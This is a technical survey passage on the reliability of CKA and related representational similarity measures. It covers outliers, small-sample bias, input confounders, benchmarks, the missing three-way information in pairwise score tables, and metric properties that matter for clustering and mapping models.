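CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analysed the effect of copying a representation matrix X and shifting some of the copy's rows by a distance c in a single direction. The shift doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction.

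Let t be the centred column that marks which inputs moved. When c is very large, the copy contains almost nothing but the pattern t, so linear CKA depends only on how much X varies along t. It approaches ‖Xᵀt‖²/(‖t‖²‖XᵀX‖), which Davari and colleagues write as

limit of CKA = ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stayed in place, m is the mean of their activations, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activations. D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is an effective number of dimensions, computed from the variances λᵢ.

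The formula also applies to a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, ρ is 0.0001. If the outlier started at an average distance from the centre and D is 25, CKA falls towards 0.0005, although the other 9,999 points have kept their positions relative to one another.

The limit describes very large shifts, but much smaller ones can also lower CKA sharply. In one experiment, the researchers drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. Linear CKA and RBF CKA at its wider settings soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 of the median distance did not change, but this setting was the weakest RBF version in the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues. In another experiment, the researchers shifted the representations of whole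 classes of CIFAR-10 pictures in a trained network's last hidden layer without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly zero, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one picture out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but only when it moved very far.

Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce whatever table of layer-to-layer CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them all look different. They also produced tables shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7% or slightly below. They retrained wide networks to remove a block of high similarity between layers, which earlier researchers had treated as characteristic of such networks,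 with little effect on accuracy. A plot of the network with uniformly high scores showed that retraining had produced them by pushing part of one class away from everything else.

These experiments show that function does not determine CKA, but they don't show how often ordinary training causes such shifts. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problem. They are most concerned about models whose training nobody controlled, such as those downloaded from public collections. But outliers also occur naturally, and their paper cites evidence that a few dominant pictures caused the block of similar layers.

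### Too few inputs for the number of units

Ordinary CKA is also too high when a layer has many units and the researcher has few inputs. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonal of each similarity table is large whatever the network computes. In a wide layer of random, independent units, the other entries are small by comparison. Two such tables are each close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the cosine between them is close to 1.

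Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) examine this bias in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with n rows and with p and q columns, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( p/(p + n + 1) × q/(q + n + 1) )

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.09 if each has 100 units, 0.50 if each has 1,000, and 0.91 if each has 10,000.

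The remedy is to leave out the diagonal and adjust the centring to match. Set the diagonal of the similarity table K to zero, and let rᵢ be the sum of row i and T the sum of all entries. Each remaining entry becomes

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between two tables adjusted in this way. It can be slightly negative, and unrelated data give a value near zero. The correction hardly affects the four-picture example, where the score falls from 0.99 to 0.98, since the agreement there is real.

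Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to another. Ordinary CKA barely fell for the scans and did not fall at all for the magnetic recordings, so nearly all of the apparent similarity was unrelated to the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and for random numbers. For the correctly ordered scans it was small but positive, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later ones. It detected no similarity to the magnetic recordings, although the researchers think cleaner data might reveal some.

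Debiasing matters less when there are many inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units. For unrelated random layers of those two widths, the approximation gives a CKA of only about 0.05 without debiasing. With debiasing, the paper's shuffled control scored at most 0.00054.

Debiased CKA is generally still biased, because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and instead study a related distance that has one.

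Scores also vary with the particular inputs chosen. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA stabilised at about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. RBF CKA with a small σ needed more, and at 30,000 images it still varied slightly more than linear CKA did at 10,000.

Neuroscientists usually record only a fraction of the neurons in a region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that this makes CKA too low, whereas using too few inputs makes it too high, and proposes an estimator that corrects for both. Correcting only for the number of inputs therefore isn't enough when comparing a fully observed artificial network with a sparsely recorded brain.

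### Similarity that was already in the inputs

Two networks can also score highly because the input images resemble each other. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network and an untrained one, though the two networks' filters looked completely different.

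Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat this as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. When they compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, CKA was 0.99. CKA was lower, at 0.95, for a trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar pictures.

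Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity table that the raw inputs can predict:

1. Compute the similarity table K₀ from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels.
2. Find the multiple α of K₀ that best fits the network's table K by least squares, α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products.
3. Replace K with K − αK₀.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues and rescale, so that the result is again a valid kernel table.
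5. Do the same for the second network, then compute CKA.

After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72, which is the expected order.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10 scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected 24% of the trained pairs and the corrected version detected 50%. Nearly all the gain came from the third and fourth blocks, and neither version detected any pairs beyond the fourth. The gain also depends on how the random networks are made. When Cui and colleagues made them by shuffling trained weights, in a preprint, ordinary CKA detected 41% of the trained pairs and the corrected version detected 51%.

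The correction matters most when the comparisons use different datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and compared each result with the original model on sentences in that language. Fine-tuning on a language less like English should have changed the model more. But ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the languages' similarity to English, compared with 0.72 for the corrected version. With several kinds of pictures, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.75. It made almost no difference to predicting accuracy on corrupted photographs (0.139 before and 0.145 after).

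Cui and colleagues expect ordinary CKA to lead to much the same conclusions as the corrected version when all the networks are compared on the same dataset. They also warn against the correction in neuroscience applications where the structure of the inputs is part of what the researcher wants to study. Subtracting that structure can remove real agreement, because both networks may have learned to preserve it.

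### Does any measure win throughout?

The broadest comparison so far is the *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which applies 24 measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, each of its six tests starts from an assumption about which networks should be more alike.

Two tests take ten networks that differ only in their random seed and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three others use groups of five networks and check whether networks are more similar within a group than between groups. The groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial feature predicted the label, or how much the researchers had altered the training inputs. The last test checks whether layers further apart in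 a network are less similar.

The table below shows four of the 24 measures on one design and dataset from each domain. Each cell gives the results for graphs, language and images, in that order. The prediction and layer tests use rank correlations. For the grouping tests, 1 means that every pair within a group scored higher than every pair between groups.

| Test | SVCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard |
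|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | 0.28, −0.14, 0.21 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.43, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 |
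| Altered training inputs | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.52, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 |

No measure was best for every type of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks, ranked first for images, though researchers rarely use it. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and SVCCA did not stand out. Even the best of the 24 measures predicted differences in accuracy poorly, scoring no higher than 0.42 in these examples.

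Small choices in preparing the data also matter. The benchmark includes two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether they first scale each matrix to length one. On the graph example, their correlations with differences in output were 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour-based measures for graphs, CKA or the related distance correlation for language, and Jaccard similarity for images. Their benchmark covers only the final hidden layers of classifiers, so the recommendations are limited to those. The assumptions behind the groups could also be wrong in places, since networks that behave identically may still work differently inside.

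*Representation biases* (2025) discusses networks in which easily learned features take up much more variance than hard ones, even when both matter equally to the output. It uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. In some cases, networks that compute only hard features looked more like networks computing easier features than like others trained on the same task. CKA is open to the same kind of error because it weights features by their variance.

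Another problem arises when activations lie on a strongly curved surface, or manifold. On a rolled-up sheet, for example, two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes-based distances as poorly suited to such surfaces and uses a rank-based measure instead.

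### Why these faults matter more across many models

The biases described here can change the ranking of pairs because they don't affect every score equally. They depend on the width of the layers, the number and choice of inputs, and the variance of particular features, which often differ between families of models.

Suppose a researcher compares a family of narrow models (256 units) with a family of wide ones (4,096 units) on 1,000 inputs, and none of the models has anything in common with any other. The approximation given by Murphy and colleagues predicts these scores for ordinary CKA:

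| Pair | Expected score with no real similarity |
|---|---|
| Two narrow models | 0.20 |
| One narrow and one wide | 0.40 |
| Two wide models | 0.80 |

A reader could easily mistake the bias in these scores for evidence that wider models converge on a common representation. Training more models would make that evidence look stronger, because every pair of wide models has the same bias and averaging does not remove it. With 50,000 inputs, the expected score for two wide models falls to 0.08.

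Brain regions raise the same difficulty. In the scans that Murphy and colleagues used, the primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and a region that responds to faces had 112. If the data from both regions were pure noise, they would score about 0.76 and 0.37 when compared with a random layer of 100,000 units on 720 pictures. The visual cortex would look twice as similar to the network only because it has more measurement points.

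Outliers and the choice of dataset can also create false groups of models. If one unusual picture dominates the activations of several models, those models can score highly with one another and poorly with the rest. If each model family's scores come from a different dataset, differences between the datasets can look like differences between the families.

Using debiased CKA and the same inputs for every model removes some of these errors. Shuffling the rows of one matrix in a pair and recomputing the score shows what score the pair would get by chance. If the models differ in width, each pair needs its own baseline, because the chance score depends on width.

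## What can a complete table of pairwise scores fail to show?

Even if every entry in the score table is exact, the table can fail to show what the models have in common. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) objects that pairwise measures offer no principled way to analyse a whole population of models at once. Two small families of models with identical score tables illustrate what the tables leave out.

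### Two families with the same scores

This example uses 16 pictures, one for each combination of four features: a (cat or car), b (black or white), c (facing left or right) and d (day or night). Each feature is +1 in half the pictures and −1 in the other half, and the four features are independent. Each model has two units, and each unit responds to one feature.

| | Family one | Family two |
|---|---|---|
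| Model 1 | a, b | d, a |
| Model 2 | b, c | d, b |
| Model 3 | a, c | d, c |
| Linear CKA of every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean canonical correlation of every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature present in all three models | none | d |

We can check the scores by scaling each feature's list of 16 values to length one. Any two models in a family share exactly one feature, so YᵀX has one entry equal to 1 and the rest are 0. Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 1, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √2, so linear CKA is 1/2. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is also 1/2.

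All three networks in family two have learned a feature that distinguishes day from night. In family one, every feature is missing from one of the networks. The two families have the same score table, so someone looking for a feature that all the networks learn could not tell the families apart from the scores.

A better pairwise measure would not help. Every pair in either family has the form {p, q} and {q, r}, and its two matrices list the eight combinations of p, q and r twice each. Reordering the pictures in the same way for both models, and swapping units where necessary, turns any of the six pairs into any other. A measure that ignores the order of inputs and units must therefore give all six the same score. This applies to SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA, Procrustes distance, mutual information and RBF CKA. The RBF CKA score here varies between 1/3 and 1/2 depending on σ, but at a given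 σ it is the same for every pair.

However, each pair needs its own reordering, because no single reordering of the pictures turns the whole of family one into family two. A pairwise measure does not require the pictures to stay in the same order across three models. A measure that also uses the pictures, such as the corrected CKA of Cui and colleagues, could give the families different scores if day and night changed more pixels than the other features did. But that difference would come from the pixels, and would not show that all three models share d.

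### The missing three-way term

The difference appears when we combine all three models in one calculation. Let the columns of E be an orthonormal basis for the space that a model's units span, as in the calculation of CCA. The model's projection matrix is P = EEᵀ. Multiplying a pattern of responses by P keeps the part that a linear readout of the model can reproduce and removes the rest. For the model with features a and b, P = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. The sum S = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ is then

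family one: S = 2aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ + 2ccᵀ

family two: S = 3ddᵀ + aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ccᵀ

The non-zero eigenvalues are 2, 2, 2 in family one and 3, 1, 1, 1 in family two. Here each eigenvalue counts the models that contain a feature. More generally, if v is a pattern of length one, vᵀPv is the share of its variance that the model can reproduce. This share is at most 1, so an eigenvalue of S can equal the number of models only if its direction lies in all of them. (Generalised CCA uses the same idea to find shared directions.)

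Pairwise scores determine some properties of these eigenvalues. Their sum is the total number of directions, which is 6 in both families. The sum of their squares is

tr(S²) = 6 + 2[tr(P₁P₂) + tr(P₁P₃) + tr(P₂P₃)] = 12

Each trace on the right is the sum of a pair's squared canonical correlations. The families first differ in the sum of cubes:

tr(S³) = 24 + 6 tr(P₁P₂P₃)

Terms involving only one or two models contribute 24 to the sum of cubes in each family. In family one, P₁P₂ = bbᵀ and the third model lacks b, so tr(P₁P₂P₃) = 0. In family two, P₁P₂ = ddᵀ and the third model contains d, so the trace is 1. The sums of cubes are therefore 24 and 30, which match 8 + 8 + 8 and 27 + 1 + 1 + 1.

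The three-way trace does not always count shared features. Consider three models with one unit each, where every pair of units has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. Whatever the signs, the canonical correlation is 0.5 for every pair and CKA is 0.25. If all three correlations are positive, the trace is 1/8 and the eigenvalues of S are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If exactly one is negative, the trace is −1/8 and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The pattern that best fits all three models has an average R² of 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

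Physicists have studied the same problem with quantum states. *Quantum circuits for measuring weak values, Kirkwood–Dirac quasiprobability distributions, and state spectra* (2023) shows that different sets of three states can have the same pairwise overlaps but three-way products of opposite sign. *Geometry of degenerate quantum states* (Avdoshkin, 2024) extends the calculation to subspaces of m dimensions. Two such subspaces are fully described by m angles, whose cosines are the canonical correlations. A group of three has 3m² − 3m + 1 independent quantities beyond these pairwise angles.

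That count is for complex numbers. Neural activations span real subspaces, for which the same reasoning gives 3m(m − 1)/2 additional quantities. Three models with 25 directions each would have 75 canonical correlations between them, plus 900 quantities that no pair determines. The score table reduces the 75 correlations to three numbers and contains none of the 900 additional quantities.

Adding a score for every group of three is not always enough either. Avdoshkin concludes that pairs and triples determine any larger collection, but the derivation relies on each pair having a unique set of best-matched directions. That condition fails when models share several features exactly, as this example with four models shows:

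- In the first family, each pair of models has one feature that the other two lack, and all four models share one more.
- In the second family, each model has one feature of its own, and each group of three has one feature that the fourth lacks.

In both families, every model has four features, every pair shares two and every group of three shares one. But only the first family has a feature common to all four. Adding the projection matrices again reveals the difference, since the largest eigenvalue of the sum is 4 in the first family and 3 in the second.

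Linear CKA compares two similarity tables using the trace of their product. *Bargmann Invariants Are Insufficient for Complete Local-Unitary Orbit Discrimination* (2026) cites a theorem that the traces of products of every length determine a set of such tables up to a common change of basis. CKA uses only the traces of products of two tables.

An ordinary pairwise measure can recover some of the missing information if the units of two models are combined and compared with the third. The mean canonical correlation is then 1.0 in family one, because the first two models together contain a and c, and 0.5 in family two, because neither of them contains c. But this calculation uses three representation matrices, so the original score table is not enough to work out its result.

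### When every pairwise score is zero

A table of zeros can also be misleading, because three models can be related even when no two of them are. Suppose each model has one unit, and the three units output a, b and the product ab, where a and b are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any two of these outputs determine the third exactly. But a alone gives no information about ab, because b is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever a is. The same holds for every other pair, so all the pairwise scores approach zero as the number of randomly chosen inputs grows.

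The four pictures used earlier to explain SVCCA and CKA have this structure. The cat or car faces left when a and b have the same sign and right when their signs differ. Someone who knows that a picture shows a cat can tell which way it faces only if they also know whether the cat is black.

In statistics, this is the difference between pairwise and joint independence. Variables are pairwise independent if each pair is independent, and jointly independent if the probability of every combination of values is the product of the values' separate probabilities. For a, b and ab, the combination (+1, +1, +1) has probability 1/4, whereas joint independence would require 1/8.

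Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013) use the same example in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*. They test for interactions by centring the three kernel tables, multiplying them entry by entry and averaging the result. The true value of this statistic is zero whenever one variable is independent of the other two taken together. With linear kernels and one unit per model, the statistic is the square of the average of the product xyz, which is 1 for a, b and ab, and 0 for a, b and c.

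The three-way trace that separates the first two families multiplies tables as matrices and detects shared directions, while the statistic for this interaction multiplies them entry by entry. The table below gives both statistics for the 16 pictures, with linear kernels and feature values of +1 and −1 for the interaction.

| Features of the three models | CKA of every pair | tr(P₁P₂P₃) | Three-way interaction |
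|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {d, a}, {d, b}, {d, c} | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a}, {b}, {ab} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the projection matrices would therefore not reveal the dependence in the last row, because the eigenvalues there are 1, 1, 1, the same as for three unrelated models.

Training methods that work on pairs can miss this kind of dependence. CLIP trains encoders for two kinds of data, such as images and text, to give matching items similar representations. In *Contrasting with Symile*, Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024) applied CLIP's objective to every pair among three bits. The first two bits were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. When they then tried to predict the second bit from the other two, accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing, even though those two bits determine it.

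They explain the result using total correlation, which measures how far a joint distribution is from the product of its separate distributions. For three variables,

3 TC(x, y, z) = 2[I(x; y) + I(y; z) + I(x; z)] + I(x; y | z) + I(y; z | x) + I(x; z | y)

where I(x; y | z) is the information that x and y give about each other once z is known. In this case every pairwise term is zero and every conditional term is one bit, so the total correlation is one bit. Saporta and colleagues propose an objective that scores three representations together. They concede that it may need more data than the pairwise version when all the dependence is between pairs.

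### Testing joint independence with dHSIC

*Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2016) extends the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, on which CKA is based, to any number of variables. The extension is called dHSIC, where d is the number of variables, and each variable can be one model's representation.

1. Compute a kernel table for each model on the same inputs.
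2. Multiply all the tables entry by entry and average the entries of the result. Call this A.
3. Average the entries of each table separately and multiply these averages. Call this B.
4. For each input, average its row in every table and multiply these row averages. Average the products over all inputs and call this C.
5. dHSIC = A + B − 2C.

With Gaussian kernels (the RBF kernels used in CKA), the true value of dHSIC is zero if and only if the variables are jointly independent. For the models holding a, b and ab, every pairwise HSIC is zero, but dHSIC is ((1 − r)/2)³, which is positive. Here r is the kernel value between the activations +1 and −1. Shuffling the inputs separately for each model gives a chance baseline, as shuffling does for pairwise scores.

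The closest use of dHSIC on neural representations is within single networks. In *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) measured HSIC between pairs of features and dHSIC on sets of ten, using image networks with 2,048 output features. Depending on the training method, 33% to 38% of the pairs passed a test of independence. dHSIC fell early in training and then levelled off, so they could not conclude that training properly optimises joint independence.

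They also tested how well one of these training methods, which encourages pairwise independence, could separate mixed signals. Pairwise independence is generally enough for linear mixtures, and there the recovered signals had correlations of 0.999 and 0.994 with the originals on two datasets. When each mixture also went through a non-linear function, the correlations fell to 0.85 and 0.87, while another method, Anica, still reached 0.98 and 0.99.

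No published work appears to use dHSIC to compare the representations of several networks. Ten models need only ten kernel tables, and the estimator can work with as few as 20 inputs, so computing time is not the main obstacle. But multiplying many tables makes the off-diagonal entries of the product very small. If σ equals the distance between two inputs in every model, each kernel value is about 0.61, and the product over ten models is about 0.007. The diagonal entries stay at 1 and can dominate the estimate, much as they do in ordinary CKA with wide layers.

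A more basic difficulty is that whole layers are rarely strictly independent. If two layers each give every input a different pattern of activations, each layer determines the other, and a sufficiently powerful test will find them dependent. dHSIC is also positive whenever any pair is dependent, so a positive value does not show that all the models share something. It is better suited to a few selected directions or features than to whole layers. Even for features, *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses pairwise HSIC to check independence, because total correlation is intractable to estimate in high dimensions.

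### Questions that pairs can answer

Pairwise scores are enough when the question is about pairs. They can show which two models are closest, or which model is most similar to a given one, because these questions only require comparing entries in the table. They are also enough for matching layers, which Kornblith and colleagues did across different architectures as well as different starting weights. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) examines whether the similarity of two models is related to how they behave together, so a score for each pair is also appropriate.

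Pairwise scores can also measure the diversity of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) averages CKA over all pairs in an ensemble and considers how minimising this average makes the models differ more. If diversity means low average similarity between members, the pairwise scores are enough to calculate it.

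Pairwise comparisons can sometimes show whether all the models share a direction. If two models have a mean canonical correlation of zero, they share no linear direction, so no direction can be common to all the models. Enough overlap between pairs guarantees a common direction. If each of M models has k directions, and one model shares at least s of them exactly with each of the others, then at least (M − 1)s − (M − 2)k directions are common to all M.

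For three models, this guarantees a common direction if s is more than half of k. The models in the first two families share exactly half, so the same scores can occur with one common feature or none. For ten models, s must be more than eight ninths of k. Even a mean canonical correlation of 0.9 would not prove that two models overlap this much, because every individual correlation could be 0.9, and then the models would not share any direction exactly.

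## What goes wrong when pairwise scores are clustered, mapped or averaged?

Researchers usually summarise a large table of pairwise scores by clustering the models, drawing a map in which similar models lie close together, or averaging the scores within each family of models. Clustering and mapping treat the scores as distances, but most similarity scores do not behave like distances. Researchers usually calculate error bars on an average as if the scores were independent, although each model contributes to many of them.

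### The triangle inequality

Mathematicians call a distance d a metric if it meets three conditions. It is zero only between equivalent items, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Going from A to C through B can't be shorter than going directly, so two models that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other.

The most obvious way to turn CKA into a distance, subtracting it from 1, can break this rule. Suppose three models process the four pictures used earlier to explain CKA. Each model has one unit that separates cats from cars and one that separates black from white, and the models differ only in the variance of these units.

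| | Variance of the cat-or-car unit | Variance of the colour unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.866 |

For models like these, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of variances.

| Pair | CKA | 1 − CKA | arccos(CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.866 | 0.134 | 30° |
| B and C | 0.866 | 0.134 | 30° |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |

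With 1 − CKA, the route through B is 0.268 long, shorter than the direct route of 0.5. With the angles, both routes are 60°, which the inequality allows.

The violation arises because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity tables. For a small angle θ in radians, the distance 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the distance. If two equal steps go in the same direction, their distances therefore add up to only about half the distance from start to finish. The angle, arccos(CKA), obeys the triangle inequality. The straight-line distance between the tables after scaling each to length one, √(2 − 2 CKA), also obeys it, and equals 0.52, 0.52 and 1.00 for these three models.

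Clustering can group models A and C because both are close to B, relying on the triangle inequality to limit how far apart A and C can be. 1 − CKA violates this inequality, so two models in a cluster can be 0.5 apart even if every member is within 0.134 of B. Williams and colleagues point out that proven guarantees for clustering and nearest-neighbour methods assume a metric.

Using 1 − CKA instead of the angle as the distance can also change which models are clustered together. Hierarchical clustering starts with each model in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Average linkage, a common version, defines the distance between two clusters as the mean distance between their members. Suppose models P and Q have merged. A third model, R, has a CKA of 0.819 with P and 0.423 with Q. A fourth, S, has a CKA of 0.629 with R and is further from P and Q than from R.

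| | R to the cluster of P and Q | R to S | Next merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.379 | 0.371 | R joins S |
| arccos(CKA) | 50° | 51° | R joins P and Q |

Single linkage uses the closest pair of members instead of the mean, and complete linkage uses the most distant pair. In both, the order of merges depends only on the ranking of pairs from most to least similar, which the arccosine preserves. Each method therefore merges the same models in the same sequence with either distance, and only the heights at which the branches join differ.

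### Distances built from the changes a measure ignores

The generalised shape metrics of Williams and colleagues provide a way to build proper distances from the start. A researcher first converts each representation matrix into a standard form, for example by centring its columns, and then chooses a set G of maps that the comparison should ignore. The distance is whatever difference remains after the best map in G:

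d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖X − YT‖

If the researcher also scales the matrices to length one, the angle between them gives a second distance, where ⟨X, YT⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries:

θ(X, Y) = min over T in G of arccos⟨X, YT⟩

Both are metrics if G meets two conditions. First, G must be a group, meaning that it contains the map that changes nothing, the map that undoes each of its maps, and the result of applying any two of its maps in a row. Second, every map in G must be an isometry, meaning that it leaves distances unchanged. If the maps are linear, G can therefore contain only rotations and reflections, which include reorderings of the units.

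The proof of the triangle inequality uses both conditions. Let T₂ be the best map from Y to Z, and T₁ the best map from Z to X.

1. Applying T₂ and then T₁ carries Y towards X. G contains this combined map, so the best direct map does at least as well: d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YT₂T₁‖.
2. By the ordinary triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖X − ZT₁‖ + ‖ZT₁ − YT₂T₁‖.
3. T₁ leaves distances unchanged, so the last term equals ‖Z − YT₂‖.
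4. The two terms are now d(X, Z) and d(Z, Y).

Linear regression does not give a true distance between models. Linear maps can stretch a representation, which changes the distances between its points, and some have no inverse. For example, suppose one model has two uncorrelated features, *a* and *b*, with equal variance, and another model has only *a*. Regression from the first model predicts the second perfectly, but regression from the second explains only half the variance in the first.

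When G contains all rotations and reflections and the matrices are centred, d is the Procrustes distance, and the angle is

θ(X, Y) = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

Williams and colleagues obtain a version of CCA by first giving every direction in each network equal variance. For two layers with the same number of units, the angle between them is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. A parameter α ranges from 0, which gives this version of CCA, to 1, which gives Procrustes alignment. Values in between limit the influence of low-variance directions.

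Taking the arccosine does not turn every score into a metric. SVCCA averages over the smaller of the two sets of directions it keeps, so a model with only feature a and a model with only feature b each score 1 against a model with both, but 0 against each other. The angles are 0°, 0° and 90°, which still violate the triangle inequality. The angle formula above avoids this because it divides by the lengths of both matrices. With features of equal variance, it gives 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the inequality.

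Williams and colleagues originally handled layers of different widths by padding the narrower one with zeros or by reducing both to the same number of principal components. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that neither step is necessary. The formulas based on ‖XᵀY‖∗ work for any two widths and still obey the triangle inequality. The proof shows that the Procrustes distance between X and Y equals a known distance, the Bures distance, between the input-by-input tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The cosine of the shape angle can also come directly from these tables:

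cos θ = tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½] / √(tr K × tr L)

The Procrustes angle and CKA therefore compare the same two tables, but Harvey and colleagues find that they are only loosely related and advise against treating them as interchangeable. When one network has features 3a and b and the other has features 3a and c, the CKA angle is 9° and the Procrustes angle is 26°.

### Triangle violations and distorted maps

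Williams and colleagues checked how often the triangle inequality fails among the 48 mouse brain regions and 2,000 image networks, using one minus the Procrustes similarity ‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖‖Y‖) as the distance. Among the brain regions, 17 of 1,128 pairs violated the inequality in combination with at least one other region. In the first layer of the image networks, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs did so. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) produced violations in 14 of the 1,128 brain-region pairs.

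We cannot infer from these counts how often 1 − CKA fails. But the same argument applies to any score that is a cosine, and Williams and colleagues expected violations mainly where many networks are close to one another, as is typical of families trained with the same design and data. On the brain data, switching from the subtracted score to the angle also changed the dendrogram, the tree that hierarchical clustering produces. The two trees were about 85% similar.

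A separate problem with two-dimensional maps is that two dimensions are often too few to show the distances between models accurately. Multidimensional scaling places each model in a space of L dimensions so that the distances between positions match the measured ones as closely as possible. Four models that are all equally far from one another do not fit on a flat page. If they are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, and a reader would see neighbours and opposites where none exist. Ten equally distant models, as ten training runs of one design might be, need nine dimensions.

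Williams and colleagues measured the distortion of each pair by dividing the larger of the true distance and the map distance by the smaller. Two-dimensional maps, the kind Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used for their recurrent networks, were highly distorted. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good fit. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the image networks.

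To make a picture, they plotted the first two principal components of the higher-dimensional positions. Projecting points onto a plane can shorten the distances between them but never lengthens them, so models that look far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full map, but models that look close may not be. In the brain data, the first component separated cortical from subcortical regions, and layers of the same region lay close together. Scaling the same data directly to two dimensions gave a qualitatively different picture.

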